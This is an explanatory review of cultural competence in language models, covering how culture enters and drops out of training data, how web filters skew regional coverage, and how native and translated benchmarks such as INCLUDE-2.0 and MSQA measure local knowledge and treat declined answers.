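# Cultural competence in large language models: training data, fine-tuning and disclosure

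## What cultural competence means in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns from enormous collections of human writing, which cover some cultures far more often and in far more detail than others. Cultural competence is the model's ability to understand people in different cultural settings and respond to them appropriately, which includes recognising when it lacks the knowledge to do so. Researchers want to know how far the mix of training text limits this ability, how far later training can correct for those limits, and whether developers should tell users where a model's cultural outlook comes from.

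*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a collection of culture-specific questions with answers that native speakers rated, gives examples of cultural mistakes by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Asked in Chinese whether it is bad to send a red envelope (a traditional gift of money) with 40 yuan in it, the model answered that it was not necessarily bad, since money is hard currency and has nothing to do with the envelope. But 40 is an unlucky sum to give, because the Chinese word for four sounds like the word for death. Asked in Arabic about "his face doesn't smile to hot bread", a Lebanese proverb about someone who always frowns, the model explained that a person who lives simply is the one who smiles. It also approved of taking food from another person's chopsticks in Japan, which Japanese table manners forbid. The model gave each answer in the language of the question,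 so the problem was not a lack of language ability. Llama 3.1 8B is old by now, so its mistakes illustrate a kind of failure but don't show how well current systems perform.

### An idea from health and social care

The term comes from American social services. In *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (1989), Cross, Bazron and colleagues wrote about agencies that served minority children with severe emotional disturbances. They defined cultural competence as a consistent set of behaviours, attitudes and policies that lets an agency or a group of professionals "work effectively in cross-cultural situations". Georgetown University's National Center for Cultural Competence still features that definition.

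Cross and colleagues placed agencies on a six-point scale from deliberate destruction of a culture to proficiency. The midpoint, cultural blindness, is the most relevant to software meant for people worldwide. Staff at a culturally blind agency mean well, but they believe that culture makes no difference and that the majority's methods suit everybody. As a result, the agency's services are close to useless for all but the most assimilated clients. A competent agency has to study its own culture as well as its clients'. If staff use "family" to mean parents and children, while clients include grandparents and cousins, a policy of "family involvement" will not work until somebody notices the difference. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to this self-study is a record of its cultural provenance: the texts its cultural content comes from, their languages and places, and the people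 who wrote and rated the training examples.

Nine years later, Tervalon and Murray-García (1998), two physicians in California, objected to the word "competence" in *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence*. They wrote that in medical training the word suggests a finite body of knowledge that a doctor can master and then show in an exam. They described a nurse caring for a Latina patient a few hours after surgery. A Latino physician noticed the patient moaning and said she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients exaggerate pain.

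Tervalon and Murray-García proposed cultural humility as a better goal: a lifelong habit of self-criticism, and efforts to balance power between doctor and patient and to work with communities as partners. It requires doctors to admit ignorance "when they truly do not know". They still saw a place for knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin, may mistake the marks on a Cambodian child for abuse. But they doubted that lack of knowledge was the main problem, and cited research from one emergency department. Latino patients there were half as likely as white patients to get painkillers for the same broken bones, yet a follow-up study found no difference in physicians' estimates of the two groups' pain.

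Researchers working on language models have kept the older name. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes cultural competence as a model's ability to respond appropriately to regional norms, moral frameworks, idioms and socio-political identities. This definition doesn't include recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The nurse's case is a good reason to include it, because a wrong generalisation about a group did more harm there than ignorance would have.

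### Where culture enters in training, and where it drops out

Developers build a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The model works through a vast number of documents, repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, comparing its prediction with the actual text, and adjusting its internal numbers slightly to improve. It learns to link red envelopes with weddings because the words appear together, without anyone teaching it the custom. It has little to learn from when few people have written about a custom, which may also happen when everyone takes the custom for granted. Guo and colleagues suggest that locals often leave everyday common sense unsaid, while people writing in foreign languages explain it and ask about it.

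A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The later training stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts with written answers, and whoever writes the examples decides what counts as a normal question and a good reply. The Aya Dataset, written by a large multilingual community, includes a request to explain the festival of Baisakh Purnima and the significance of visiting Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace in Nepal. A dataset made up mostly of mathematics and code has little room for such questions. Translating English examples into other languages adds little cultural knowledge, since the translated questions are still about the same places.

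In preference tuning, a person or another AI system judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind of answer. The judge's background therefore matters. A rater who grew up avoiding the number four would mark down the reply about hard currency, while one unfamiliar with the custom might well prefer it because it seems sensible.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, labelled 5.6 million items from public datasets to see where culture appears. Explicit cultural content was most common in pretraining text, scarcer in the data for fine-tuning and preference tuning, and almost absent from the worked problems that developers use to train reasoning. If that is typical, it weakens the common assumption that the knowledge is already in the model and only needs elicitation, which means getting a model to use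 what it has, for example by wording the prompt differently. However, the labels show only what a model had the chance to learn, and Sahu and colleagues do not know how much of its learning from pretraining the later stages overwrite. Culturally adaptive fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning on material chosen to make a model fit one or more cultures better. The amount overwritten matters for this method because reviving knowledge a model partly retains is different from teaching it something new.

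### Four ways of framing culture

What counts as cultural content depends on how one defines culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues sorted 20 benchmarks (standard tests for models) into four groups by the idea of culture behind each. The example questions below come from the material that Sahu and colleagues labelled or used to instruct their labelling program.

| Culture as | What a test looks for | Example question |
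|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions, foods, holidays | Which publishing house brings out the literary magazine *Gunzo*? |
| Preference | A group's moral, social or political attitudes | I hated that we voted for Brexit and still feel European. What do you think? |
| Dynamics | Conduct and meaning in a particular situation | What would be an appropriate gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt? |
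| Bias | Stereotypes about a group | I took a Japanese friend and a British friend to a party. Who is a rude guest? |

The question about the rude guest cannot be answered from the information given, so a model that picks either friend is relying on a stereotype.

Most of the 20 benchmarks mainly test knowledge and preference, which are the easiest to turn into questions with a marking scheme. AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that anthropologists tend to see culture as something people do with one another and argue over, which makes dynamics more central. In practice the categories overlap. The envelope example involves both a fact, how the number four sounds, and a matter of conduct, what to put in the envelope. AlKhamissi and colleagues class NormAd, a set of etiquette stories from 75 countries, as preference, while Sahu and colleagues gave their labelling program one of its stories as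 an example of dynamics. Human judges also had trouble. When Sahu and colleagues had three people label the same items, agreement on the cultural labels ranged from 0.24 for French items to 0.57 for Korean ones on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scheme is useful for seeing what a benchmark leaves out, but any exact count of "dynamics" in a dataset deserves some suspicion.

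### Speaking, knowing, agreeing and adapting

The word "competence" also covers several abilities, and a model can have one, such as speaking a language, without the others. The question about *Gunzo*, a Japanese magazine, was in Swahili, so answering it correctly requires Swahili but no knowledge of East Africa. Learning a language also does not guarantee that a model learns its speakers' culture. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) reviews tests with the CAMeL benchmark in which even models built only for Arabic favoured things associated with Western culture over Arab ones.

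A model can give accurate facts about a culture without matching its values. For example, it may correctly report that most people in a country disapprove of divorce, but give the answer most common somewhere else when a user asks for its own judgement. Cultural alignment usually means how closely a model's stated values or judgements match those of a given population. A model does not necessarily align best with the country where it was built. The same review cites a comparison of ten models that matched American values better than those of their home countries. Alignment does not guarantee competence, and competence does not require alignment, just as a guest can behave well at an Egyptian wedding without sharing the hosts' views on marriage.

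Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, think the remaining ability, adapting to an unfamiliar setting, matters most, and they argue for this with a thought experiment. A shipwreck splits two pairs of friends between two islands connected by a telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It understands nothing about life on land, but it learns the patterns in each pair's messages so well that it can cut the wire and answer for the far island without anyone noticing. Then another wreck splits a third pair, with their own shared past, between the islands. The newcomer on the first island asks to speak to their friend on the other, but the octopus has never seen a message between these two.

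The octopus could say that the friend is not there, which in a real system would mean refusing service to some groups. It could bluff with the patterns it already knows, much as models invent details about cultures they have seen little of. Or it could stop at fixed intervals to listen and learn. Saha and colleagues liken current work, including fine-tuning on curated cultural data, to this periodic listening, which helps with the pairs already on the islands, but new pairs keep arriving. They want the octopus to notice for itself that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going in the meantime, and learn the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

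Saha and colleagues argue that there are too many cultures for any dataset to cover. In their view, any combination of region, ethnicity, religion, age or interest can define a culture, so dog lovers from Albuquerque count as one, and all of these cultures change over time. Almost everyone belongs to at least one group that the training text covers thinly. The researchers therefore call for meta-cultural competence, which has two parts. Variational awareness is a sense that practices differ, and roughly how much, even where the details are missing. Explication and negotiation means telling the user what the system assumes and asking for the information it lacks.

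Driving gives them a way to measure variational awareness. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. A model that has to say which side people drive on, with no country named, ought to be unsure, and the doubt should go once the question mentions Kenya. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts a number on this:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible answer. For the true distribution H is 0.92 with the country left out and 0 with it put in. A model with variational awareness should show a fall in the same direction.

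Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about everyday practices, asked first without naming a country and then for each of five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on 48 per cent of the questions for India and the United States, 40 per cent for China and Kenya, and 24 per cent for Iran. The countries ranked differently on accuracy, with the United States lowest at 36 per cent. A model's factual knowledge and its sense of variation may well be separate, but 25 questions to one small model cannot establish this, and Saha and colleagues offer the experiment only as an illustration. The measure is also flawed because a model can score better by becoming surer of a wrong answer.

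Their larger argument has a limit that is hard to see in the octopus example, which is that asking the user works only when the user has the missing knowledge. The person with the red envelope and the guest travelling to Egypt both asked because they were unsure of the custom. A variationally aware model could at least reply that gifts of money follow local rules and that it was unsure of them. That is better than a confident mistake, but the model would still need another source for the fact about the number four. Saha and colleagues concede that aiming for knowledge alone might be practical in the short term, but argue that it will not scale. This is a strong reason to add adaptation to the goals, but a weaker reason to rank it above knowledge.

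### Nations and languages as stand-ins

Much of the research sorts people by country or language, and both are rough substitutes for culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, object that politics, colonial history and shifting economies produce borders, and that people inside them differ in ethnicity, language and religion. SeaExam, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Another benchmark, LLM-GLOBE, treats Arabic as representing a single Middle Eastern culture, which also leaves out Arabic speakers elsewhere.

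Sahu and colleagues found that the cultural passages in CulturaX, a large collection of web text for pretraining, unevenly cover countries that share a language. In Spanish, 32 per cent were about Spain, 13 per cent about Mexico, which has more than twice as many people, and 4 per cent about Chile. In Arabic, Egypt had the largest share at 19 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 6 per cent for Morocco. Even a perfect sample of one country would miss a good deal about any one person in it. Tervalon and Murray-García borrow the example of a patient who is Mexican American, a man, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles, and only he can tell the doctor which of these bears on his illness.

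Researchers who use the proxies anyway have practical reasons. Surveys and labelling schemes that sort people by country let them compare many populations and models at once. Annotators also agree on location far more easily than on culture. For the English items, their alpha was 0.32 on the cultural labels and 0.90 on location, and agreement on location was higher in six of the seven language sets. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves would keep the nation as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties, partly because regulation may require it.

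Saha and colleagues add a defence from the user's side. A system needs a starting point with a new user, and the user's cultural background gives it a reasonable first guess, which it can correct as the conversation goes on. The defence depends on that correction, which the nurse in the recovery room failed to make despite the patient's moaning.

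## How much culture the training data contains

A large language model's training data runs to billions of documents, so measuring how much of it concerns culture requires taking a sample and having a program label it. Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs, part of the AI company Cohere, drew their 5.6 million items from ten public datasets and labelled them with Cohere's model Command A. The model assigned each item a subject, a task, a place and a cultural category. The category could be any of the four ways of framing culture described above, a catch-all called "general culture", or none. A separate program identified the language.

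The table covers four of the datasets. CulturaX, mentioned earlier, contains web text for pretraining. Dolci Instruct contains prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning. UltraFeedback contains prompts with answers rated by an AI system, for preference tuning, and OpenThoughts contains worked problems for training reasoning.

| Dataset | Stage | Cultural share of all items | Mathematics and code as share of all items | Cultural share within humanities and arts |
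|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% | 50% | 49% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% | 9% | 36% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% | 93% | 26% |

Post-training data can contain much more cultural content than this. Cultural items made up 68 per cent of the community-written Aya Dataset and 50 per cent of PRISM, which also came from a wide range of contributors. Real use falls between these datasets and Dolci. In ShareLM, a collection of conversations that people had with AI systems and donated, 24 per cent of prompts were cultural, about twice the share in Dolci.

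### Why the share falls

Sahu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the choice of subjects. Developers have recently concentrated on mathematics, code and reasoning, and an algebra problem rarely involves culture. Mathematics and code make up half of the Dolci sample and nearly all of OpenThoughts, but only about 0.1% of the web documents.

That cannot be the only reason, because the share of items with cultural content also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88 per cent of the web documents to 49 per cent in Dolci, 36 per cent in UltraFeedback and 26 per cent in OpenThoughts, although the OpenThoughts figure is based on only 73 items. In the social sciences, the figures are 87, 39, 32 and 22 per cent, in the same order. In medicine, 30 per cent of the web documents had cultural content, compared with 6 per cent of the Dolci prompts.

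The counts for each subject allow a rough estimate of how much each reason contributes. If Dolci covered subjects in the same proportions as CulturaX but kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 26 per cent of it would be cultural. If it kept all its mathematics but had CulturaX's cultural share within each subject, about 35 per cent would be. Both figures are well below 65 per cent and well above the actual 12, so both reasons matter, and the fall within subjects matters slightly more. Cutting back on mathematics alone would therefore make up only part of the difference.

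### How far to trust the figures

Cultural material doesn't decline quite as steadily from one training stage to the next as Sahu and colleagues suggest by calling the pattern a funnel. They write that UltraFeedback contains less cultural material than Dolci. This is true within most subjects, but UltraFeedback contains more overall because mathematics makes up 4 per cent of it, compared with 42 per cent of Dolci. The developers' choice of content seems to matter more than the stage at which they use a dataset. The figure for cultural material in Dolci is also probably too high, since the researchers excluded its sections on code and the use of software tools before sampling it.

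A more serious problem is that the labels cover different text at each stage. The pretraining labels are based on whole web pages, while the later ones are based only on prompts, and in conversations only on the user's side. A page of several thousand words has many more chances to mention a festival or a local dish than a one-line prompt, so some of the fall within subjects must come from the method. Sahu and colleagues reasonably assumed that a cultural prompt would get a cultural answer, but a prompt that names no culture can get one too. If the prompt asks for a short story about a wedding, the answer has to include some particular food, clothes and ceremony, and a model in fine-tuning learns from the answer. A fair comparison of the stages would require labelling prompts and answers together, or cutting the web pages down to the length of a prompt.

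The category of general culture is very broad. The examples in the labelling model's instructions include an addition problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees and a request to translate a book passage from Russian into Korean. Nearly 95 per cent of all translation requests received a cultural label. General culture and factual knowledge were the largest cultural categories in every dataset. Much of the 65 per cent of CulturaX labelled as cultural therefore only mentions something that belongs to a particular place, rather than explaining how people live.

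The web sample also has a different mix of languages from the real web. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, which makes English at most about an eighth of the total. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) estimates that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and that languages of poorer countries have little text online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Sampling languages evenly is sensible for comparing them, but the 65 per cent figure does not describe the data a model would be trained on if it used CulturaX in its natural proportions.

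The disagreement among human judges described earlier also makes these figures less certain. The judges worked on 100 prompts in each language from the Aya Dataset, so nobody checked the labels on web pages or reasoning problems. Agreement between the labelling model and the majority of the judges, on the same scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.61 for Hindi to 0.11 for Chinese in traditional characters. Some of this disagreement is about which kind of culture an item contains, rather than whether it contains any. Errors of this size could easily change a figure like 12 or 18 per cent, but they could hardly turn 0.8 per cent into 65. The contrast between web text and reasoning data therefore holds, although the exact size of each step is uncertain.

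### Which places the text describes

Cultural text is more geographically concentrated in some languages than in others. Of the Portuguese cultural items that the labelling model could assign to a place, 74 per cent concerned Brazil and 11 per cent Portugal, followed by the United States, Spain and France with about 1 per cent each. Angola and Mozambique were not in the top five, although Portuguese is the official language of both and each has roughly three times as many people as Portugal. In German, 63 per cent of the items concerned Germany, 9 per cent Austria and 6 per cent Switzerland. English was much less concentrated, with 18 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for India and between 3 and 5 per cent each for Britain, Australia and Canada.

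Sahu and colleagues tested the effect of adding languages one at a time, starting with English. The number of places kept growing, because text in a new language usually adds new places. Amharic text, for instance, is mostly about Ethiopia but also covers Eritrea. The cultural share, however, soon levelled off, because it depends on what kind of text people have collected. If 60% of English web pages and 60% of Amharic pages are cultural, so are 60% of the combined pages. Aya's high share came from asking contributors in many countries to write about what they knew.

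Across all languages, India appeared most often in the cultural items in both CulturaX and Dolci. Sampling languages equally probably raised its count in CulturaX, where each Indian language in the sample supplied as many documents as Spanish did. But the Dolci sample was not balanced in this way, so that can't be the whole explanation. Only one African and one South American country were among the top 50 in CulturaX. Sahu and colleagues add that a model will find it hard to learn about a neglected region even when the language spoken there is well represented, as with Angola.

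A second audit covers far more text but measures it more crudely. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) processed all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text. Their program inferred each document's region from signs in the web address, such as a national ending or a country code, and from earlier crawl records of the same site, without reading the page itself. It assigned a region to 26 per cent of the documents, so any map of this web text leaves out the other 74 per cent.

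Among the documents with a region, some parts of the world had more than a hundred times as many as others. The gap was far larger between single combinations of language and country. English from Britain had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa from Malawi had 546. Every large region had at least 50 documents for each of the 14 cultural categories in the audit, though 50 is very few out of 30.9 billion.

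An earlier version of the same audit found nothing about the Caribbean in any category. The researchers had sampled only about a fiftieth of the English text, and much of what is on the web about the Caribbean is in English. When they used all the English text, the gap disappeared. The CulturaX figures may well have the same problem, since Sahu and colleagues also reduced English much more than other languages. Such a sample will underrepresent places whose inhabitants write mainly in English.

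Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared the topics of text from places that share a language. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when two sets of documents have the same mix of topics. It was 0.079 between Egypt and Morocco for Arabic, and 0.071 between India and the United States for English. To see how much of this could be chance, they randomly split the documents from a single place in half and compared the halves. The distance was less than 0.002 in 95 per cent of cases. Chance therefore doesn't explain the differences between countries, and language alone is a poor guide to a collection's topics.

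It is harder to tell whether the differences are cultural. Two people who sorted the topics into cultural categories agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, and the automatic labels matched their consensus in 22 per cent of cases. In about a third of the language and country combinations, more than half of the documents came from a single website, so what looks like a small country's culture may be one publisher's output. In some combinations, all of them came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a page farm full of machine translation.

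### What filters remove

Before training a model on web data, developers remove spam, repeated pages, offensive material and text in the wrong language. Many then keep only the pages that a scoring program rates highly. Each step can unintentionally change the mix of cultures in the data.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, one of the first studies of this kind, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that computers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of the pages in C4, an English collection. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 per cent, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. In a sample of 175,000 pages, fewer than 30 would be hosted in Nigeria. The true imbalance is probably smaller, since a writer in Lagos may well use an American server, but it would have to be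 much smaller to be unimportant.

The makers of C4 removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally made for search suggestions. Only 31 per cent of the removed pages were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or same-sex marriage. Using a statistical model of dialects, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

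Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 existed before the word-list filter, because of the web itself or earlier cleaning. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the documents after the filter, which implies about 0.11 per cent before. One earlier step kept only pages that a program judged to be English with at least 99 per cent confidence.

Language checks of this sort removed pages from some regions more often than from others. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators, and used that page to work out who had made each site and where. They then ran ten common filters on another page from each site. Although all the pages were at least mostly in English, a language checker called CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some pages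 included a second language, and in other cases the program misread English text full of foreign names. Topic explained part of the gap, since many East Asian sites sold equipment and consisted largely of product lists. But pages from Asia still scored lowest on all the language checkers after the researchers allowed for topic and length. They found no clear link between a country's scores and its wealth.

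The quality filters in the same study selected pages largely by subject. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pages by similarity to Wikipedia, 26 per cent of the pages about research and universities survived, compared with the 10 per cent expected if subject made no difference. *QuRating* (2024), which describes a later selection method, reports a similar pattern on the same websites. Choosing a tenth of the pages by how much expertise they seemed to require kept 18 per cent of those about research and universities, but 7 per cent of those about food and restaurants. Pages about food are likely to describe customs, so selecting for expertise is likely to remove some everyday cultural material from a model's training data.

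Many developers now filter web pages by scoring them for educational value, and the scores depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the best-known filter, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and about 6 or 7 per cent of the pages changed from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The study did not look at culture, but a grandmother's account of how her village celebrates a wedding is unlikely to read like an encyclopaedia, and the results suggest that the filter would be more likely to accept it if it did.

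Filters designed for one language can also work badly in another. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred AI system, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of C4's tests. *propella-1* (2026) compares web text in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish, all cleaned in the same way. The text still differed between languages in quality and especially in how commercial the pages were, so a single pass mark would be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. All six languages are European, and the differences may well be greater among languages from other regions.

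None of this proves that filtering makes a model less competent, because filters also remove a lot of rubbish. The best evidence on the other side comes from Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated about five million web documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English filters. Then they trained a small program to predict those scores from the original text. They used this program to pick the top tenth of pages in each language and trained models on those pages.

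English notions of quality do not seem to have harmed these models' local knowledge. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 61.6 per cent right when its filter had learned from translated examples. A model whose filter had learned from examples in each language got 61.4 per cent. With a filter trained only on English text, the score was 59.3 per cent, so the translated examples seem to have helped.

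The CulturalBench comparison was between one filter and another, with no model trained on unfiltered text. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 38.0 per cent, and those trained on filtered text scored between 37.8 and 38.6. The similar scores are reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the models with 8 billion parameters had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) before the experiment, and the filtered text added less than 1 per cent to that. Both tests also mainly measure knowledge of facts, which an educational filter would be expected to keep, so they might not detect a loss of informal text about manners and everyday conduct.

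### Who makes the datasets

Filters work on text that already exists, but much post-training data exists only because someone decided to write or collect it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) catalogues datasets and counts the organisations and countries behind each one. Four of its video collections, Kinetics, Ego4D, MPII and Project Aria, each have makers in a single country. People in one country can gather material from many, so the makers' location does not settle what a dataset contains, and video is only indirectly relevant to language models. Location matters more for prompts and ratings, which depend directly on their makers' decisions. The gap between Aya's 68 per cent and Dolci's 12 per cent gives some idea of how much difference such decisions can make.

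The source of a text also affects how it describes people, which can't be measured by counting cultural items. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. Two training datasets with the same amount of text about Arabs could therefore portray them quite differently, depending on who published the text.

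## Tests of local knowledge and customs

Audits of training data show what a model could have learned about a culture, and researchers test what it did learn by asking it questions. The cheapest way to do this in many languages is to translate an English test, usually MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with an American slant. The alternative is a native test, with questions written in the language itself from local sources such as school exams, driving tests and dictionaries.

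### Translated and native tests

A translated test shows whether a model can answer questions from one country in the language of another. But it keeps the original answers, and Roh, Ju and Lee object in *XLQA* that the right answer may depend on the place. The voting age and the speed limit, for example, differ among Spanish-speaking countries.

Whether translated and native tests rank models similarly depends on the subject. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models translated versions of MMLU, along with seven native tests, in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, tau was 0.89, and the top five models were the same on both tests. For questions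 about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51.

Model rankings on translated and native tests may be similar only because strong models do well at everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's native score from its size and its reading ability in the language, then checked whether adding its translated MMLU score improved the prediction. It clearly did for four of the seven tests, including the Swedish exams. They found no significant improvement for the Swedish facts, but these were the only questions without answer options, which may explain some of the mismatch. On the Danish citizenship test, the rankings agreed well, with a tau of 0.82, but the translated score explained only another 0.9 per cent of the variation between models. A translated test can therefore rank models roughly correctly while measuring little of their local knowledge.

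*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor to INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge mentioned earlier. It collects over 220,000 native questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted by how local the knowledge was. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, got 86.4 per cent right on regional facts that English reference works also cover, but 75.2 per cent on facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local historical figures. The average gap for the four commercial models was 14.5 points.

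The models as a group did no better than chance on 13.6 per cent of the questions about regional facts, whether they were asked in the original language or in English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Nigeria was also nearly absent from C4, the English web collection described earlier, which fits the idea that models lack this knowledge because they have seen little relevant text.

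The English versions can also be used to test whether the language of a question affects what a model can recall. On the most local facts, GPT-5.5 got 72.5 per cent right in the original language and 63.4 per cent in English. Some of that gap probably comes from poor translations, which GPT-5.5 produced and people did not fully check. GPT-5.5 also did 2.7 points worse in English on subjects such as mathematics, where place makes no difference. Subtracting this leaves a gap of about 6 points in favour of the original language, and the same calculation for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives a similar figure.

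Most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better in English overall. But their weaker grasp of other languages can hide a similar advantage in recalling local facts in the local language. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 10.1 points lower in the original language than in English on questions where place made no difference, but only 0.3 points lower on the most local facts. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a comparison of roughly 80 models, likewise reports that the models were more proficient in English but nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language.

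### MSQA

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by elimination. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,064 short-answer questions, which cover English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each has a single answer that dates from 2023 or earlier and should not change. The subjects are history, beliefs, social customs, language, and cultural products and symbols. One question in Malay is about how many times the gong sounds at the end of a Murut Kolor burial for a man, and how many times for a woman.

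To make the test difficult, the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, then replaced or rewrote some of those that the models usually got right. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that a model knows half of what there is to know about a culture. This selection may also have put later GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao models at a disadvantage compared with Gemini and Claude, since related models tend to make similar mistakes. The answer key also has errors. One example in the paper gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal, but this happened in 1815.

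Chen and colleagues asked 21 models every question five times, in the question's original language. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 21, marked the answers. The table shows the results for six of the models in per cent.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct when it answered | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
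| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 27.6 | 26.2 |

The models' ranking varied by language. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had an F-score of 55.7 in Chinese and 30.9 in Thai, while GPT-5.5 scored 44.5 in Chinese and 58.5 in Thai. Both models answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the reversal.

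Comparing one model's scores across languages is riskier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.7 in French and 52.8 in Japanese, but the Japanese set contained more hard questions. For the same reason, OpenAI warned against ranking languages by their scores on IndQA, its test of Indian languages and culture, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*.

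Chen and colleagues think that models do best on the cultures their training text covers best. They did not examine that text, but a small experiment with the French questions supports the idea. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 11 of the 84 questions correctly (13.1 per cent), compared with 3 (3.6 per cent) for Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model of the same size. Mistral 7B, a larger European model, answered 19 correctly. French training text probably helped, but all these scores are far below those of the leading models, so a local focus did not make up for small size.

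Newer models may do much better than the 21 models in the MSQA study. In *PUMA* (2026), a Polish test with images, Claude Fable 5 scored 76 on history and culture, compared with 62 for Claude Opus 4.7. On contemporary life, they scored 62 and 36 respectively. These gains are large but cover only one country.

### Is declining to answer a failure?

The F-score combines the share of all questions that a model got right, C, with the share it got right among those it answered, A. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

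F = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

For Claude Opus 4.7, this gives 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 / (39.5 + 64.5) = 49.0. The model came seventh, behind its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It ranked this low partly because it declined 38.8 per cent of the questions. Yet it gave fewer wrong answers than any other model, and when it answered, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often.

The F-score penalises a refusal less than a wrong answer, but it still rewards guessing. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts. Each attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if correct, 2 to the numerator, so an attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with a score of 49 out of 100 gains from guessing whenever its chance of being right is above about one in four.

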